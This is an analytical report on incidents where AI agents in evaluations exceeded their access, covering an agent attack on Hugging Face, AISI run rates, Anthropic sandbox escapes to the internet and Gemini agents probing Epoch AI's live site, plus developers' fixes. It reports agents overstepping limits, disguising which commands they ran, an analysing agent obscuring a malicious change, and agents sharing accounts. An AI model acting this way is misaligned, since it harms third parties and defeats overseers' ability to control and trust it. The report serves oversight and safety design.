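Before an interpretability agent starts, someone should try each forbidden action from the agent's position, because a developer can't confirm that access restrictions work by reading its own settings or prompts. The tests should include actions that go through shared services. An interpretability platform would have many of these, such as the server running the target model and the storage for activations. A limit on exported data would have to apply to the agents' combined total. Even then, it would offer little protection against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the stolen data belonged to someone else and the agents mostly needed to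 send out commands.

Restricting access makes some tasks impossible, and the incidents also suggest that impossible tasks encourage agents to exceed their access. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also found that errors in some of its prompts had led agents to believe there was no permitted solution, although agents sometimes exceeded their access even when they had the instructions they needed.

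An interpretability agent might face a similar problem if it had only chat access and a developer asked it to identify the attention heads behind a behaviour, or if it were searching for a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Tighter access would make an attack less likely to succeed but could make the agent more likely to attempt one. A developer should measure attempts separately under each access regime, include some tasks that have no solution, and give full marks to an agent that correctly reports that a task can't be solved.

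METR found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, that the agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. These cases were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs or different logs. An interpretability agent with the same ability could report a measurement it never made, so the server that runs the experiment should produce the log, and the agent should have no control over it.

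The transcripts in METR's investigation were so long that the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse them. Interpretability teams will recognise this problem. One of these agents described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that this was deliberate, but couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators elsewhere.

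Other features of the incidents apply less well to interpretability agents. Agents in cybersecurity tests are told to break into something, so one that attacks the wrong system is partly following its instructions, whereas interpretability agents receive no such instruction. Missing safeguards also played a part in the incidents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product software and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI also says that internal research often runs without production safeguards, and interpretability agents would probably work in that setting.

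The incidents suggest that capable agents will take what seems useful for a task, which for an interpretability agent could include the target model's weights or the file that describes the target's hidden behaviour. They provide little evidence that agents have stealing models as a goal, because none of the three organisations reported a theft of model weights and Anthropic says Claude made no deliberate attempt to escape its test environment.

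### Why the rates are hard to interpret

AISI's runs provide the clearest rate, because AISI reported how many there were and what happened in them. Agents exceeded their access in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 11 to 35 per cent, but they weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

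Anthropic found its six runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate can't be compared with AISI's, because Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and didn't say how many of them gave it a live connection and a reason to use it. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, in addition to the original three.

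The proportion of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and 700 joined. If it launched 20,000 or more, that is at most 3.5 per cent. But METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. A low average rate may therefore mean only that few agents had the opportunity to join.

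These organisations were also reporting on themselves. METR's investigation was independent, and METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover both and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

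The count excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April and went undetected for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. AISI's monitor detected an unusual type of internet traffic, so an agent that caused the same trouble over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

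### What the developers changed

OpenAI shut down every model in the research model's family and locked down the weights, moving the saved versions into restricted storage and removing the copies from their original research locations. It also barred high-risk tasks from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and put two independent layers of network controls around them. These network restrictions address a gap in the July setup, in which the agents had no direct internet connection but could use a service that had one.

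OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. The 30-minute rule may be more valuable, because in June staff had an alert and let the run continue.

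Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. OpenAI has since said it plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently during training and define when such behaviour should halt a run. Anthropic is removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, and has added a pre-release test with a misconfigured task that has no permitted solution. It also introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers, mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

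AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block actions, along with checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a blog post on andreyex.ru relaying a report by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment that a company called Trajectory Labs ran in October. The company asked agents for the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm. The instructions were extreme,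 but as in the earlier cases, the agents had an impossible task and an open connection.

In November, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) listed other systems that agents had entered during training or evaluation, including Australia's Medicare statistics service. In one case, agents altered another organisation's database.

As of November 2026, no developer or government appears to have published a binding rule on when research agents may access model weights. OpenAI's lockdown came closest, but it covered one family of models and followed an incident. The company's broader changes mostly govern where agents run and what they can connect to, and don't address whether an interpretability agent should be able to read the weights of the model it studies.
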